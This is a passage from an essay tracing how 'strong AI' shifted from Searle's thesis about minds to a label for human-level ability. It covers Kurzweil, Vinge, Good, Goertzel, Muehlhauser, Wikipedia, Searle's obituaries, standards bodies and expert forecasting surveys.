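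Kurzweil also saw a contradiction in the example. Searle supposes that the computer answers questions in Chinese convincingly without understanding the language. Kurzweil thought this was impossible, because a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that did not understand Chinese. If he was right, a machine that talks as well as a person must understand what it says, and the mindless robot that Searle considered clearly possible in 1980 could not exist, at least if it could hold an ordinary conversation.

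This is the main reason the ability sense would have seemed natural to Kurzweil. He could define strong AI by what the machine does and expect understanding to come with it. But his appeal to a competent questioner doesn't prove much, because the questioner in Searle's example would find no mistakes. Kurzweil also needs to show that no program could keep answering this well without understanding, which is the claim the Chinese Room was designed to challenge.

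Kurzweil also objected to the scale of the thought experiment. He wrote that a program that could answer so well would have to be as complex as a human brain, and that the man would spend millions of years working through billions of pages. He added a version of the systems reply, which places the understanding in the whole pattern of the program and the man's notes. Searle replied that he had never imagined a man could carry out all those steps, and that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer.

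Searle and Kurzweil made more progress on the difference between simulating a thing and making one. Searle's review had pointed out that a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that a properly designed *artificial* stomach could. He said he meant "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain's causal powers, a third category between simulations and the real thing. He gave early examples, devices that already replaced the function of parts of the brain in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease.

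Searle had insisted since 1980 that a thinking machine would need the causal powers of the brain, so Kurzweil was claiming to meet Searle's condition. Searle objected that "functionally equivalent" could mean either that the machine behaves as if it were conscious or that it really produces conscious states. His pocket calculator was functionally equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to arithmetic problems, but it did not produce the conscious thoughts he had while doing arithmetic.

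Searle seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. An artificial stomach works because it chemically breaks down an actual pizza, and everyone agrees that this is digestion, but there is no such agreement about what understanding is. A functionalist would say that understanding is a kind of information processing, so a computer doing the right processing would understand just as an artificial stomach digests. That may be correct, but Kurzweil's example works only if it is. His medical cases don't settle the matter either. A device that restores someone's hearing works inside a person who is already conscious, so we can infer little from its success about a machine made entirely of such devices.

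Kurzweil was less fair about the biology. He wrote that, according to Searle, you can't be conscious if you "don't squirt neurotransmitters" or go through some other specific biological process. Searle replied by quoting his own review, which, like his 1980 paper, had allowed for conscious machines with a different chemistry. Searle would still have objected to the machine in the *Forbes* essay, a computer whose power Kurzweil measures in calculations per second.

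Other futurists found Searle's argument equally unconvincing. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, complained that Searle was again using a "hoary" argument. He wrote that it showed a wide gap between certain intuitions in Western philosophy of mind and the findings of the new sciences of mind.

### Whether Kurzweil meant to keep Searle's sense

Kurzweil was more careful about consciousness than about understanding. He wrote in the letter that "we cannot penetrate subjective experience with objective measurement". According to Searle, Kurzweil's 1999 book predicts "overwhelming evidence" that computers are conscious, and this evidence comes down to how the machines would behave. The two positions are compatible if Kurzweil meant that the behaviour would convince people without measuring the experience behind it. Even so, a machine's ability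 would not prove that it is conscious, and Kurzweil's definition of strong AI does not address this.

The gap also gave him a practical reason to leave consciousness out, because he wanted to forecast when strong AI would arrive. If no measurement can detect subjective experience, nobody could check a forecast of conscious machines, but people can test whether a machine has the full range of human skills. Kurzweil does not give this reason himself, but it fits his use of figures for processing speed, prices and scanning resolution.

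In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's doubts about copied minds are mostly about identity. He imagines copying the contents of a brain into a computer and asks whether the result would be "really me" or someone else who had mastered all his thoughts and knowledge. Both possibilities assume that the copy is someone, whereas Searle would have asked first whether it had a mind at all. A few lines later, Kurzweil writes more cautiously of "entities that act very much like we do", so he could see the difference between acting like a person and being one, but his terminology didn't reflect it.

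In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil complained that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier simply assumed a computer could not be "as subtle" or "as conscious" as the human brain, and said that Searle, too, assumed his conclusion. Kurzweil treated doubt about a computer's subtlety, which is a matter of ability, as the same kind of mistake as doubt about its consciousness, which is not. That helps explain how Searle could appear among the "critics of strong AI" even after Kurzweil had started to define strong AI by ability. Searle had granted that machines might perform as well as people. But Kurzweil held that convincing performance requires understanding, so in his view anyone who denies that a computer could understand also denies that it could perform convincingly.

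Kurzweil replaced Searle's definition, and probably thought he was losing very little by it. In *Forbes*, he used the phrase "which I describe as" to present the definition openly as his own rather than Searle's. He understood Searle's thesis, since he believed it and had defended it against Searle himself. He kept that belief but used "strong AI" for the machine that he expected to prove it true.

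People could adopt Kurzweil's definition without sharing his beliefs about machine understanding. Someone could learn from *Forbes* that strong AI meant the full range of human intelligence, agree that it was coming, and have no opinion about whether it would understand anything.

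## Strong AI in early singularity writing and the turn to "AGI"

By February 1998, more than four years before Kurzweil's 2002 reply to *Red Herring*, some futurists were using "strong AI" to mean superhuman machines. That month the philosopher Max More wrote about a thread on Searle to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. More (1998) objected that some of the early posts used "strong AI" differently from the philosophy of mind, where it means "not more-than-human AI" but the claim that software alone can produce consciousness.

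More didn't quote the posts he had in mind and said he hadn't read the whole thread, so we can't tell from his message how common the newer use was. But he would have had little reason to rule out "more-than-human AI" unless someone had used "strong AI" that way. Kurzweil may have picked up the ability sense from people like these or arrived at it on his own.

Many of these futurists were interested in superhuman machines because of the intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a run of improvements. The argument requires the machines to be highly capable but not to have minds, though the people who made it often wrote about minds.

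### Vinge's "awake" computers

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that popularised the idea of the singularity, doesn't use the phrase "strong AI". Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

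Vinge mixed words for ability with words for minds. He wrote of "human equivalence" and "greater than human intelligence", but also of "machine sapience" and "self-aware machines". He listed four ways the singularity might come about. The first was computers that are both "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and the second was that large computer networks might "wake up".

Vinge used "strong" and "weak" for two kinds of superhuman ability. "Weak superhumanity" would be a mind like ours running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be better in some further way that he found hard to describe. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. His reference list includes Searle's 1980 paper, so he had probably met "strong AI" there, but the essay doesn't connect that phrase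 with his own terms.

Vinge wrote that the singularity might never happen if either Searle's or Penrose's critique of "the practicality of machine sapience" was valid, and he called their arguments "widely respected". In that case, he thought, we would have very powerful computers but nothing would ever "wake up", and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

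This makes sense for Penrose, because a limit on what programs can do might stop computers from taking over the design work. But Searle's argument sets no such limit, so "practicality" is the wrong word for what he disputed. If he is right, computers might still automate all the design work and bring about the singularity without understanding anything.

Vinge was not much worried by either critic. In his reference list he recommended a reprint of Searle's paper for the "excellent critique" that comes with it. He also reported on a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. That answers Searle's question, but the singularity doesn't depend on that question. The participants' disagreement about hardware was more relevant. A few thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor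 of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which would mean the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Others have treated Searle's argument as a forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Chinese Room paper among the five predictions it examines, alongside Kurzweil's 1999 book. Searle's prediction, if it is one, concerned understanding, not ability.

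### The intelligence explosion step by step

Vinge took the core of his argument from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper he quoted at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human, however clever. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
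3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Some of those machines are better still at designing machines, and so on.
5. So machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument requires the machine to have certain abilities, but not a mind. The first step defines the machine by how well it performs. The second only classifies a kind of work. The third concerns the quality of the machine's designs, which people can check by building and testing them. The fourth repeats the third with a better designer each time, and the fifth compares the abilities of machines and people.

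A variation on the Chinese Room makes the same point. Suppose the Chinese symbols are about computer chips instead of restaurants, and the people outside can read Searle's replies as plans for a better chip. Searle has no idea that he is designing anything, but the chip works. A computer with this chip could then follow the rules for designing the next one, and would do so much faster than he did.

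Designing a good chip probably requires understanding chips in the everyday sense, because we say that people understand chips when they can design them, find their faults and predict how they will behave. But these are all abilities, and a machine that had them could do what the argument requires whether or not it understood anything in Searle's sense.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine might be better than its designers and still progress only slowly on its successor. That would be a good reason to doubt the explosion, but it has nothing to do with minds either.

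Good also assumed more ability than his argument needed. A machine that was superhuman at designing machines and useless at everything else would be a narrow AI, but it could start the same run of improvements. So the intelligence explosion doesn't require strong AI in either sense.

Despite this, Vinge described the explosion as an awakening. If it happened in a world full of networked devices, he wrote, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He imagined the researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic. In a discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hal Finney (1998) argued that people might predict some posthuman behaviour, just as ants can predict some human behaviour. His point was about behaviour, but he expressed it by saying that the "mental life" of posthuman beings may be beyond our imagination. However, "posthuman" can include enhanced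 people, and nobody doubts that they would have minds.

Some of this talk about minds was justified. Vinge also wondered how we should treat machines equivalent to humans, some of which might only process digital signals, and he cited Good's rule about treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He hoped that people might become their own successors and live as long as the universe allowed. How we should treat a machine may well depend on whether it has a mind, and few people would want to live on as a machine without one.

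### Both senses on the mailing lists

The Extropians also debated strong AI in Searle's sense. In the same month as More's complaint, a thread on the list was a poll of members for and against the "Strong AI Hypothesis". One member, who signed as Hal, explained this as the view that "all you need to be conscious is to execute the right kind of program". This is a claim about minds, but he then identified the right kind of program as "an AI program" and said that no examples were yet known to exist. He evidently meant something much more capable than Schank's restaurant programs, which already existed and were called AI.

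More said that he had major doubts about strong AI in the philosophers' sense. He wasn't convinced that a massive lookup table would be conscious. Someone with his doubts could still expect machines to become more capable than people, and so predict strong AI in the other sense.

In January 2006, a few months after *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the mind sense was still in use on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Re: No More Searle Please*, a contributor replied to someone who had summarised Searle as claiming that no additional understanding arises anywhere in the room, "and so Strong AI is false". This inference only makes sense if "strong AI" is a claim about minds, because a lack of understanding in the room wouldn't show that a machine lacked human-level ability. The contributor complained that Searle used vague language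 at the crucial points of his argument, but didn't object to this use of "strong AI".

The newsgroup comp.ai had a similar exchange in 2004, in a thread that included Wang and Malcolm (2004). One contributor gave what he called the "generally accepted definition" of strong AI, the belief that machines doing logical processing are in some way thinking. Another replied that this was a philosophical definition that began with Searle, and wondered what the "information requirements" would be from a computer science point of view. A belief has no obvious information requirements, so the second contributor seems to have been thinking of strong AI as something to build.

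The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, used other labels for its subject. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) analysed general intelligence as a complex system of interdependent, specialised processes. It arranged them in five levels, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Although "thoughts" is a mental term, Yudkowsky used it here for one part of a system he divided by function. The institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), described the organisation as "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". By January 2012 the institute was "studying AGI safety", according to the introduction to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012).

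### Gubrud's definition and Legg's suggestion

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. They could resemble the brain but didn't have to, and they didn't have to be "conscious" or have "any other competence" that their work did not require.

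Gubrud explicitly excluded the question of consciousness, which Kurzweil's later definitions of strong AI left out. The words "any other competence" are odd, though, because they suggest that consciousness is one more skill, whereas Searle thought that no amount of skill guarantees it.

Gubrud had a practical reason to define the term by what machines can replace. He was worried about arms races in which fully automated factories produce weapons at enormous speed. The systems he had in mind would do jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, and a country whose enemy had them would be in the same danger whether or not the systems understood anything. He thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people. It would not get tired, it would have direct access to fast processors and databases, and engineers could copy it without putting each copy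 through twenty years of education. Citing Vinge, Gubrud also restated the intelligence explosion, which he described as machines working as engineers on their own improvement, without saying that they would have to become conscious.

Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin arrived at the same term independently of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled that around 2002 they were editing a book about approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but came to prefer it to the other suggestions, and he only found out about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

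"Real AI" was ambiguous in much the same way as "strong AI", since "real" could mean intelligent rather than simulating intelligence, or good enough to deserve the name. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, which was due to appear in this book, gives the book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the editors used both labels for a time. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) dates the term's coining to 2007, the year it gives for the book's publication. That is ten years after Gubrud's paper and five after Yudkowsky's draft.

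The definition still referred to minds under the new name. In their introduction to the book, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that AGI systems, loosely speaking, "possess a reasonable degree of self-understanding". This could be a requirement about ability, since a program that uses an accurate model of its own workings to find and correct its faults understands itself in a useful sense. But Searle would deny that such a program understood anything about itself. The phrase does not specify which kind of self-understanding an AGI must have.

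### Goertzel's objections to "strong AI"

Goertzel wrote that Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for pretty much what Goertzel called AGI. One of Goertzel's two objections to the term was that the opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. It also seemed inaccurate, since Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but Goertzel and Pennachin found this unsatisfactory.

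His other objection was that "strong AI" already had a specific meaning in philosophy. Goertzel also raised this objection in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), his reaction to *The Singularity Is Near*. He preferred "AGI" because Kurzweil's term overlapped with Searle's better-known one. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the paper that December, with both "Strong AI" and "AGI" among its keywords.

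However, Goertzel's account of the older meaning is wrong. He described strong AI as Searle's hypothesis that if an intelligent system behaves as if it has a mind, "we should assume it actually has a mind". Searle's hypothesis, which he named in order to refute it, was that the right program guarantees a mind. Goertzel's version is about behaviour and is closer to Turing's proposal, and someone could accept it as a sensible policy without accepting the hypothesis Searle described. Even people who avoided the term "strong AI" because of Searle seem not to have always remembered what he meant by it.

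The 2007 paper also gives a reason to want a term that doesn't mention minds. Goertzel praised Kurzweil's scenario, in which engineers first reach human-level AI by emulating a human brain, as one plausible future. He rejected the computer scientist Drew McDermott's arguments against a singularity through self-improving AI, made in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). But Goertzel also described an alternative in which human-level AI first arrives in virtual worlds, through systems that are not much like humans. Even a functionalist, who would expect a faithful emulation of a brain to have a mind, could not assume that such a system has one. People can still ask how capable the system is without deciding whether it has a mind.

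By 2011 Goertzel openly acknowledged the faults of his own term. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, because any system will be better at some kinds of problems than others, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg had helped collect more than 70 definitions of it. Goertzel had also proposed a formal way to separate how general an intelligence is from how great it is. Because of that distinction, the phrase "human-level artificial general intelligence" in the title of his 2007 paper is not redundant.

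### Muehlhauser's four tests

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser tried to make the term "AGI" precise enough to test in *What is AGI?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He directed MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He was answering a common complaint that nobody can say much about AGI because it is ill-defined. He began with general intelligence, which he described as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or roughly the capacity to achieve goals in many different areas without wasting resources.

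To show what this excludes, Muehlhauser imagined a team that combined many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI". It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He admitted that individual people are rather like this too. But the Kludge AI might not be able to solve an unfamiliar problem or apply what it had learned in one area to another, so he did not count it as general.

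He then discussed four tests, in what seemed to him to be increasing order of difficulty:

- In the Loebner Prize version of the Turing test, a program has to convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation that also includes sound and images.
- In the coffee test, a robot has to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee.
- In the robot college student test, which Goertzel proposed, a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and get a degree.
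- In the employment test, which comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, machines have to be capable of doing economically important jobs, whether or not anyone actually uses them to replace people.

The mindless robot that Searle described in 1980 could pass all four tests. "AGI" was an improvement on "strong AI" in this respect, because someone who defined it by one of these tests was clearly talking about what machines can do. A philosopher who agreed with Searle could accept that a machine had passed and still argue about whether it understood the judges' questions or knew that it was making coffee.

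The tests require different levels of ability. Most adults could make coffee in a strange kitchen, but Muehlhauser doubted that any one person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of important jobs. He called this standard a bit "unfair" but defended it, arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of those exams given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster. Two forecasters who agree about what machines will be able to do in every future year could therefore give different dates for AGI if one used the coffee test and the other the employment test. In 2013 "AGI" could refer to either standard, just as "strong AI" in Kurzweil's writing had covered both matching people and exceeding them.

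Muehlhauser also saw that a machine might pass a test without having the general ability the test was meant to detect. In 1958 Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, and in 1976 Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. By 2013 machines had outplayed the best humans for about 15 years, but Muehlhauser still thought AGI was several decades away. He wrote that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Google had since built one with the help of what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance. He chose the employment test for the time being, but expected to replace it with another definition within 20 years.

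## How encyclopedias, newspapers and standards passed on the second meaning

In July 2022, the opening of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gave "strong AI" as another name for AGI, the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". The article added that "some academic sources" reserve "strong AI" for programs that experience sentience or consciousness.

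This reverses the history by making the ability sense look like the ordinary meaning and the mind sense look like an academic restriction of it. The editors also wrote that academics use "strong AI" for conscious programs, whereas Searle had used it as the name of a thesis.

The definition of AGI contains the word "understand", the word Searle and his critics were arguing about. Here it seems to have its everyday meaning, in which understanding a task means knowing how to do it. But a reader who had just learned that strong AI was AGI could easily conclude that any strong AI understands things by definition.

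### Two senses in one article

The opening of the Wikipedia article said that "strong AI" and AGI are usually the same thing, although its editors knew about the difference. Further down, after the history of AI and a long discussion of brain simulation, they credited Searle with coining "strong AI" and noted that futurists such as Kurzweil use it for human-level AGI. They also wrote that for academic AI research "strong AI" and AGI are "two very different things".

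Elsewhere in the article, the editors switched between the two senses without telling the reader. In the history section, they wrote that most mainstream AI researchers hope to develop strong AI by combining programs that solve smaller problems. In the philosophy section, they quoted Russell and Norvig as saying that most AI researchers "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis". Both statements can be true, since a researcher may hope to build a very capable machine and not care whether it has a mind.

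The meaning also changes between two neighbouring paragraphs on consciousness. In one, the editors wrote that a machine with "this form of strong AI", meaning one with traits such as consciousness and sentience, might have rights, as animals do. In the next, they wrote that "it remains to be shown" whether any of these traits are necessary for strong AI. If strong AI meant a machine with a mind, a mind would be necessary by definition. The question is open only if strong AI means human-level ability, which a machine might have without being conscious.

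The phrase "this form of strong AI" implies that the mind sense is one variety of the ability sense, as if strong AI came in conscious and unconscious forms. Searle's thesis doesn't fit this classification because it doesn't require any particular level of ability.

According to the article, researchers informally call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would take the general intelligence of a person, "or strong AI". The article's example is translation. To translate as well as a person, a machine would have to read and write both languages, follow the author's argument, know the subject and reproduce what the author intended. Answering any question in Chinese as well as a native speaker looks at least as demanding, so the program in the Chinese Room, which Searle invented to refute strong AI, would count as strong AI by this definition.

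### How the article explained Searle

The editors presented Searle as distinguishing two hypotheses: the strong AI hypothesis, that an AI system can think and have a mind and consciousness, and the weak AI hypothesis, that it can only act as if it does. Like Russell and Norvig's first statement of the strong AI hypothesis, their version leaves out the claim that the right program is enough for a mind. Searle allowed for man-made minds, so he could have accepted the hypothesis that the editors described him as rejecting.

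They correctly explained that Searle called the first hypothesis "strong" because it makes a stronger statement. They then wrote that it assumes "something special has happened to the machine" beyond all the abilities we can test. A supporter of strong AI, the view Searle was attacking, would deny this, because Searle thought that a machine needed something more than the right program and strong AI holds that it doesn't.

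Wikipedia also claimed that Kurzweil's strong AI would be the same as Searle's if consciousness were necessary for human-level AGI. That assumption would imply only that every human-level machine is conscious. A conscious machine could still be below human level, and a program that gave a computer the mind of a dog would be enough to prove Searle's opponents right. The assumption also would not show that the program alone produced the consciousness, which is what Searle disputed.

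The word "weak" caused at least as much trouble, because it has three meanings in the article's second paragraph. The editors first defined weak AI as a program "designed to solve exactly one problem". They added in brackets that academic sources use the term for programs without consciousness or a mind. They then cited an argument that current AI fits the "weak-AI hypothesis", because researchers can use models of the mind to understand the mind without pretending the models are minds. This is nearly what Searle meant by weak AI in 1980. The editors warned readers not to confuse this hypothesis with the contrast between general and narrow AI, although they had begun the paragraph by equating weak AI with narrow AI.

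These meanings are incompatible. According to the philosophy section, a weak AI machine would behave exactly like a strong AI machine and differ only in having no conscious experience. A program that solves exactly one problem could not behave like a machine with the full range of human abilities. The editors also called Searle's weak AI hypothesis "equivalent", for AI research, to the claim that AGI is possible. Since they had given "strong AI" as another name for AGI, this made the weak AI hypothesis equivalent to the claim that strong AI is possible.

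### Machines that fit neither word

If weak AI is a program for one problem and strong AI is a machine that can do everything people do, systems in between fit neither definition. By 2022 this had become a practical difficulty. Wikipedia's editors described GPT-3, a language model OpenAI developed in 2020, as able to perform many tasks without specific training. They cited a VentureBeat article by Gary Grossman, who wrote that by consensus GPT-3 was not AGI, though some considered it too advanced to call narrow. They also mentioned DeepMind's Gato, a 2022 system that could perform more than 600 tasks. Neither system was designed for just one problem, and the editors did not present either as AGI. This difficulty does not arise when strong AI is a claim about minds, because the number of tasks a program can perform does not affect whether running it is enough for a mind.

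Even older systems fitted the definition badly. The article reports that in 2017 the researchers Feng Liu, Yong Shi and Ying Liu gave intelligence tests to "weak AI" such as Apple's Siri. The best score was an IQ of about 47, roughly that of a six-year-old, compared with 27 in similar tests in 2014. Siri answers many kinds of request, so it is not a program for exactly one problem. "Weak" here seems to mean that the systems were not very capable, which is how most English speakers would understand the word.

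A small change of wording also lowered the standard for AGI. Muehlhauser's employment test covered a long list of jobs, but the 2022 Wikipedia article required only that a machine "performs an economically important job" at least as well as people do. A machine that could do one such job and nothing else would pass. Because the article presented this test as a way to confirm human-level AGI and gave "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, a narrow AI could qualify as strong AI.

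### From a definition to a list

The encyclopedia now has a separate entry for "strong AI" that only lists what the phrase may refer to: AGI, the philosophical position that Searle's argument concerns, or superintelligence. This is more accurate than calling the phrase a synonym for AGI with an academic exception. It also preserves the uncertainty in Kurzweil's usage, since AGI matches or surpasses people and superintelligence far surpasses them. But a reader who looks up the phrase after seeing it in a newspaper still has to work out from the context which meaning the newspaper intended.

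The encyclopedia's references show part of how Kurzweil's usage reached it. Editors now cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and his *Forbes* essay, both from 2005, to support "strong AI" as a name for AGI. They cite him accurately, but he had offered the usage as his own, whereas the encyclopedia lists "strong AI" among the names by which AGI "is also known".

It is harder to show who learned the meaning from Wikipedia. Tyler is one likely case, because he cited only Wikipedia in his talk and made the same mistake about Searle's weak AI as the 2022 article. But his talk is undated, and he may have taken the mistake from Russell and Norvig's textbook instead.

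### Obituaries of Searle

Searle's death in 2025 gave journalists a reason to explain his argument to people who had never heard of it. He died on 17 September, according to Scroll.in's *John Searle (1932-2025)*, an obituary by the philosopher Bhaskarjit Neog. Neither this obituary nor Semafor's short notice, *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), includes the phrase "strong AI". Two examples cannot establish what most newspapers did, but they show that writers could explain the Chinese Room without using Searle's name for the view he was arguing against.

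Semafor wrote that Searle's thought experiment "argued that AI could never be conscious". Searle's conclusion was more limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument's narrow conclusion as a claim about programming a digital computer. A conscious artificial brain, if we count it as AI, would refute the claim that AI could never be conscious, but not Searle's argument.

Semafor's notice also replaced understanding with consciousness. Searle connected the two, but the man in the room is conscious throughout yet does not understand Chinese. The rest of the summary correctly explains that the man responds appropriately without understanding, and that Searle believed computers do the same when they execute programs. A careful reader could therefore use this explanation to correct the broad claim before it.

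Neog's obituary in Scroll.in came closer to the original argument. He asked whether AI can "think" or understand what it does, and presented the question as newly important because of the public's fascination with large language models. In his version of the example, the person produces "flawless responses" without knowing what the symbols mean. He concluded that computational processes cannot generate real understanding, "however sophisticated" they are. That phrase shows that Searle was not predicting poor performance, so a reader who had used a fluent chatbot could see that its fluency was not a counterexample.

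Neog also asked whether such systems replicate the "cognitive architecture" of human minds, "as many scientists would have us believe". That question concerns the half of strong AI that most short accounts omit, the claim that a program can explain how people think. A language model might write as well as a person by very different means, so its success would not establish that claim even if the model understood every word.

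Leaving out "strong AI" probably helped the readers of both pieces. If a newspaper had reported in 2025 that Searle argued against strong AI, readers who knew only the ability sense would have thought he expected machines to remain less capable than humans. They might then have taken the progress of language models as proof that he was wrong. Keeping the phrase would have required explaining both meanings, which is hard to do in a two-paragraph notice.

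*The Passing of John Searle (1932-2025)* (Schenck, 2025), a personal blog post rather than a newspaper obituary, does use the phrase "strong AI". Schenck knew Searle mainly for his early philosophy of language, which scholars had applied to biblical texts in the 1980s and 1990s. He summarised Searle as arguing that strong AI would still not have consciousness.

This summary makes no sense in Searle's vocabulary, because nobody could accept his "strong AI" and also say that the machine has no mind. But it is reasonable if "strong AI" means a machine with human-level ability. Schenck conveyed the idea fairly well, but used "strong AI" in a newer sense, for something Searle was prepared to imagine rather than the claim he denied.

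### Governments and standards bodies

The German government's 2018 AI strategy reportedly kept the words "strong" and "weak" but defined both by ability. This would be a natural choice for a ministry, because an official document needs terms that people can apply to actual systems, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine has a mind. A ministry can choose between funding research on machines that solve particular problems and on machines that match human ability generally, and officials can judge the results without taking a position on the Chinese Room argument.

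The international standards bodies ISO and IEC replaced the terms instead. Their 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, has a clause titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI" and formally defines only the second pair. A narrow system deals with defined tasks, while a general one handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily.

"General" and "narrow" can roughly replace "strong" and "weak" in the ability sense but not in the mind sense, although the word "from" in the clause's title could suggest that they are simply better names. Even in the ability sense, the meanings differ. A system that did a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, but did each one worse than most people, could count as general AI under the standard. It would fall short of the human-level intelligence that Kurzweil called strong AI in 2002.

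## What expert surveys asked, and how their answers were reported

The best-known surveys on when AI will match people asked about simulating intelligence, passing tests or doing jobs, not about "strong AI". Two of them coined a new term to avoid the old ones. Any confusion between minds and abilities in the results therefore came from other words in the questions or from later summaries of the answers. Some smaller poll may have used the phrase, but the usually quoted forecasts don't depend on it.

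By January 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, knew of twelve surveys about the timing of "human-level AI". In summarizing their results, it merged a few slightly different meanings of that term. These differences matter a good deal, even between questions that are only about ability.

### Simulating every aspect of intelligence

Participants at AI@50, the 2006 Dartmouth conference where Kurzweil gave his paper on strong AI, answered an informal poll of seven questions. One question, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, was "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" Of those who answered, 41% chose "More than 50 years" and 41% chose "Never". AI Impacts does not know how many people answered. At most 18% chose anything earlier, so the median answer was "More than 50 years" if "Never" counts as later than any date.

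The wording is close to that of the proposal for the 1956 workshop, in which the founders of the field conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). In his report on the workshop's anniversary, Moor explains their shared vision as the idea that "computers can be made to perform intelligent tasks", which is about ability.

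Muehlhauser pointed out that some respondents at AI@50 may instead have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness, and that many of those surveyed were probably college students, not experts. Someone who thinks that conscious experience is part of human intelligence, and that no computer will ever have it, would naturally answer "Never". But the question used the word "simulate", and Searle, who accepted that computers could simulate a mind, could have given a date. The 41% who said "Never" may therefore include both people who doubted that machines would ever be so capable and people who doubted that they would have minds, and nobody can now separate the two groups.

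An earlier survey has a similar problem. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* summarises the answers that William Bainbridge reported in 2005 from 26 contributors to a series of reports on converging technologies. They estimated when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", and their median answer was 2085. Searle had pointed out to Kurzweil in 1999 that the second phrase is ambiguous, and the 26 contributors had to choose a meaning for themselves.

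AI Impacts' summary also changes the question slightly. It gives 2085 as the year AI would be able to "functionally replicate a human brain", but Bainbridge's contributors were estimating when people would have the knowledge and computing power to build such a machine, which could be years before they built one.

### Four milestones in 2009

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when AI would reach four particular milestones. These were passing a Turing test, passing a test at third-grade level (about age eight), doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and reaching superhuman intelligence. They published the full results in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

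The sample was small and far from typical of AI researchers. A summary of the survey in h+ Magazine (2010) lists students, four faculty members, researchers from companies and independent organisations, and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. Most were optimistic that AGI would come fairly soon, which is unsurprising because they were attending a conference about it.

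A forecast of when a machine will pass the Turing test is about what the machine will be able to do, so a respondent who agreed entirely with Searle could have answered 2040 without expecting the machine to understand the conversation.

destinyland's submission of the results to the technology site Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, described the milestones accurately. Seven of the experts expected work of Nobel quality within 20 years, and five of those expected superhuman intelligence along with it. The headline is about ability, but it mentions only surpassing people, which fits just one of the four milestones and not, for example, passing third grade. It conflates matching human ability with exceeding it, as Kurzweil often did.

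### Why Müller and Bostrom made up a term

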